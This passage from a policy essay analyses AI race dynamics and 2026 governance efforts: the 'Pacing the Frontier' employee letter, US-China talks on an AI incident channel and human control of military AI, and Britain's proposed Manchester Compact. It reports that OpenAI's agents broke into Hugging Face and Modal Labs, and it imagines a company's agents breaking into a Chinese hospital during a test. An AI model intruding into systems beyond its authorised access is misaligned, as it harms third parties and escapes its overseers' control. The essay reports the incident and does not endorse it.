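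The argument that sabotage will tempt states anyway is persuasive, but it is much less certain that sabotage would produce a stable balance. In 2025, Harris and Harris recommended operations against Chinese projects to protect an American lead. China would have trouble telling that kind of sabotage from sabotage meant to keep both countries safe.

### Advisers who disagree with their own group

Some of the people most worried about AI want democracies to stay ahead, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the clearest example. Barnett and Scher based their US National Project scenario partly on his writing. In June 2026 his company called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown in developing new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The next month Amodei warned that authoritarian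 governments might build more powerful models than the United States, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. These positions are compatible if he wants everyone to slow down together and expects the United States to keep its lead until they do. But a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the proposed pause was meant to preserve that lead.

Some security professionals favour limits. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, signed it. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 would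 put a similar ban into law.

Others object to the race without asking for a ban. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, co-wrote the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' practitioner survey, whose respondents leaned slightly towards caution over speed. He and Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, advise AI companies to build the capacity to test and verify their systems instead of putting resources into "the capability race everyone is already running". They present this capacity as a competitive advantage, in the tradition of the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall, who looked for lasting strengths that a rival couldn't easily match.

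### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its model training as a result. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

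A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. By 2 August, Willison put the number of signers at 1,324. Among them were Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had left to start his own company.

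The signers wrote that AI research might soon become automated and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They described a race much like the one in the models, with each company and country under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (text reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked Washington to back work with other countries on the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown at the frontier would require.

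As The Decoder pointed out, the letter calls for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a pause, and its signers disagree about what should happen next. That makes it closer to the off switch than to the halt. Someone who expects the United States to race for years could sign it, as could someone who wants to stop next month. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies don't think they can slow down alone, but it doesn't show how many would support a slowdown if the tools existed.

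### What the United States and China agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. The White House published a fact sheet on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed the main points the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. According to both, the two countries have set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and have agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

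The wording of the American and Chinese texts is almost identical, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", a term Trump prefers, where the Chinese text uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's text gives no sign of this. The difference is small, but it shows why it is worth checking what each government has published before calling something an agreement.

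Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the U.S.-China alert channel and what notice each side would give. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. The channel would help if Washington used it to say quickly that this was an accident. But the company might not have told the government yet, and officials might hesitate to admit a weakness that China could exploit. On 12 November the two governments were still developing the channel and planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

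About a week after the September summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. He and Xi met again in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. There Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

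Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was the most substantial commitment reported from the talks, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released afterwards contained it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither government had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, or only that a commander switches on a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

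| Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | In writing, in both governments' texts |
| Channel for AI incidents | In writing as a plan, with "incident" undefined |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" | In American texts only |
| Exchange of testing practices | Reported plan |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's spoken account |
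| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remark, without details |
| A limit on the speed or scale of AI development | No reported agreement |

Security writers and safety experts can both support an incident channel, because it lowers the risk of accidental war without making either country fall behind in the race. Because it doesn't slow the race, it does little to address the concerns of people who think the race itself is the danger. Regular talks might still make a later agreement easier by giving each side a better idea of whether the other would hold back.

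### Britain's proposed compact

Britain has suggested a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

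None of these four subjects limits how fast countries develop AI, so a government could sign the compact and keep racing. Independent checks would matter most to safety experts, because the checks could give countries some of the information they need to slow down together. The checks are also the hardest part for security officials to accept, since an inspector who can judge whether a model is safe may also learn how capable it is.

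The G20, whose members include the United States and China, normally works by consensus. Trump's position in Shenzhen makes binding global rules unlikely while he is president, although he might accept principles that each country applies for itself. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so a long negotiation could also delay that law.
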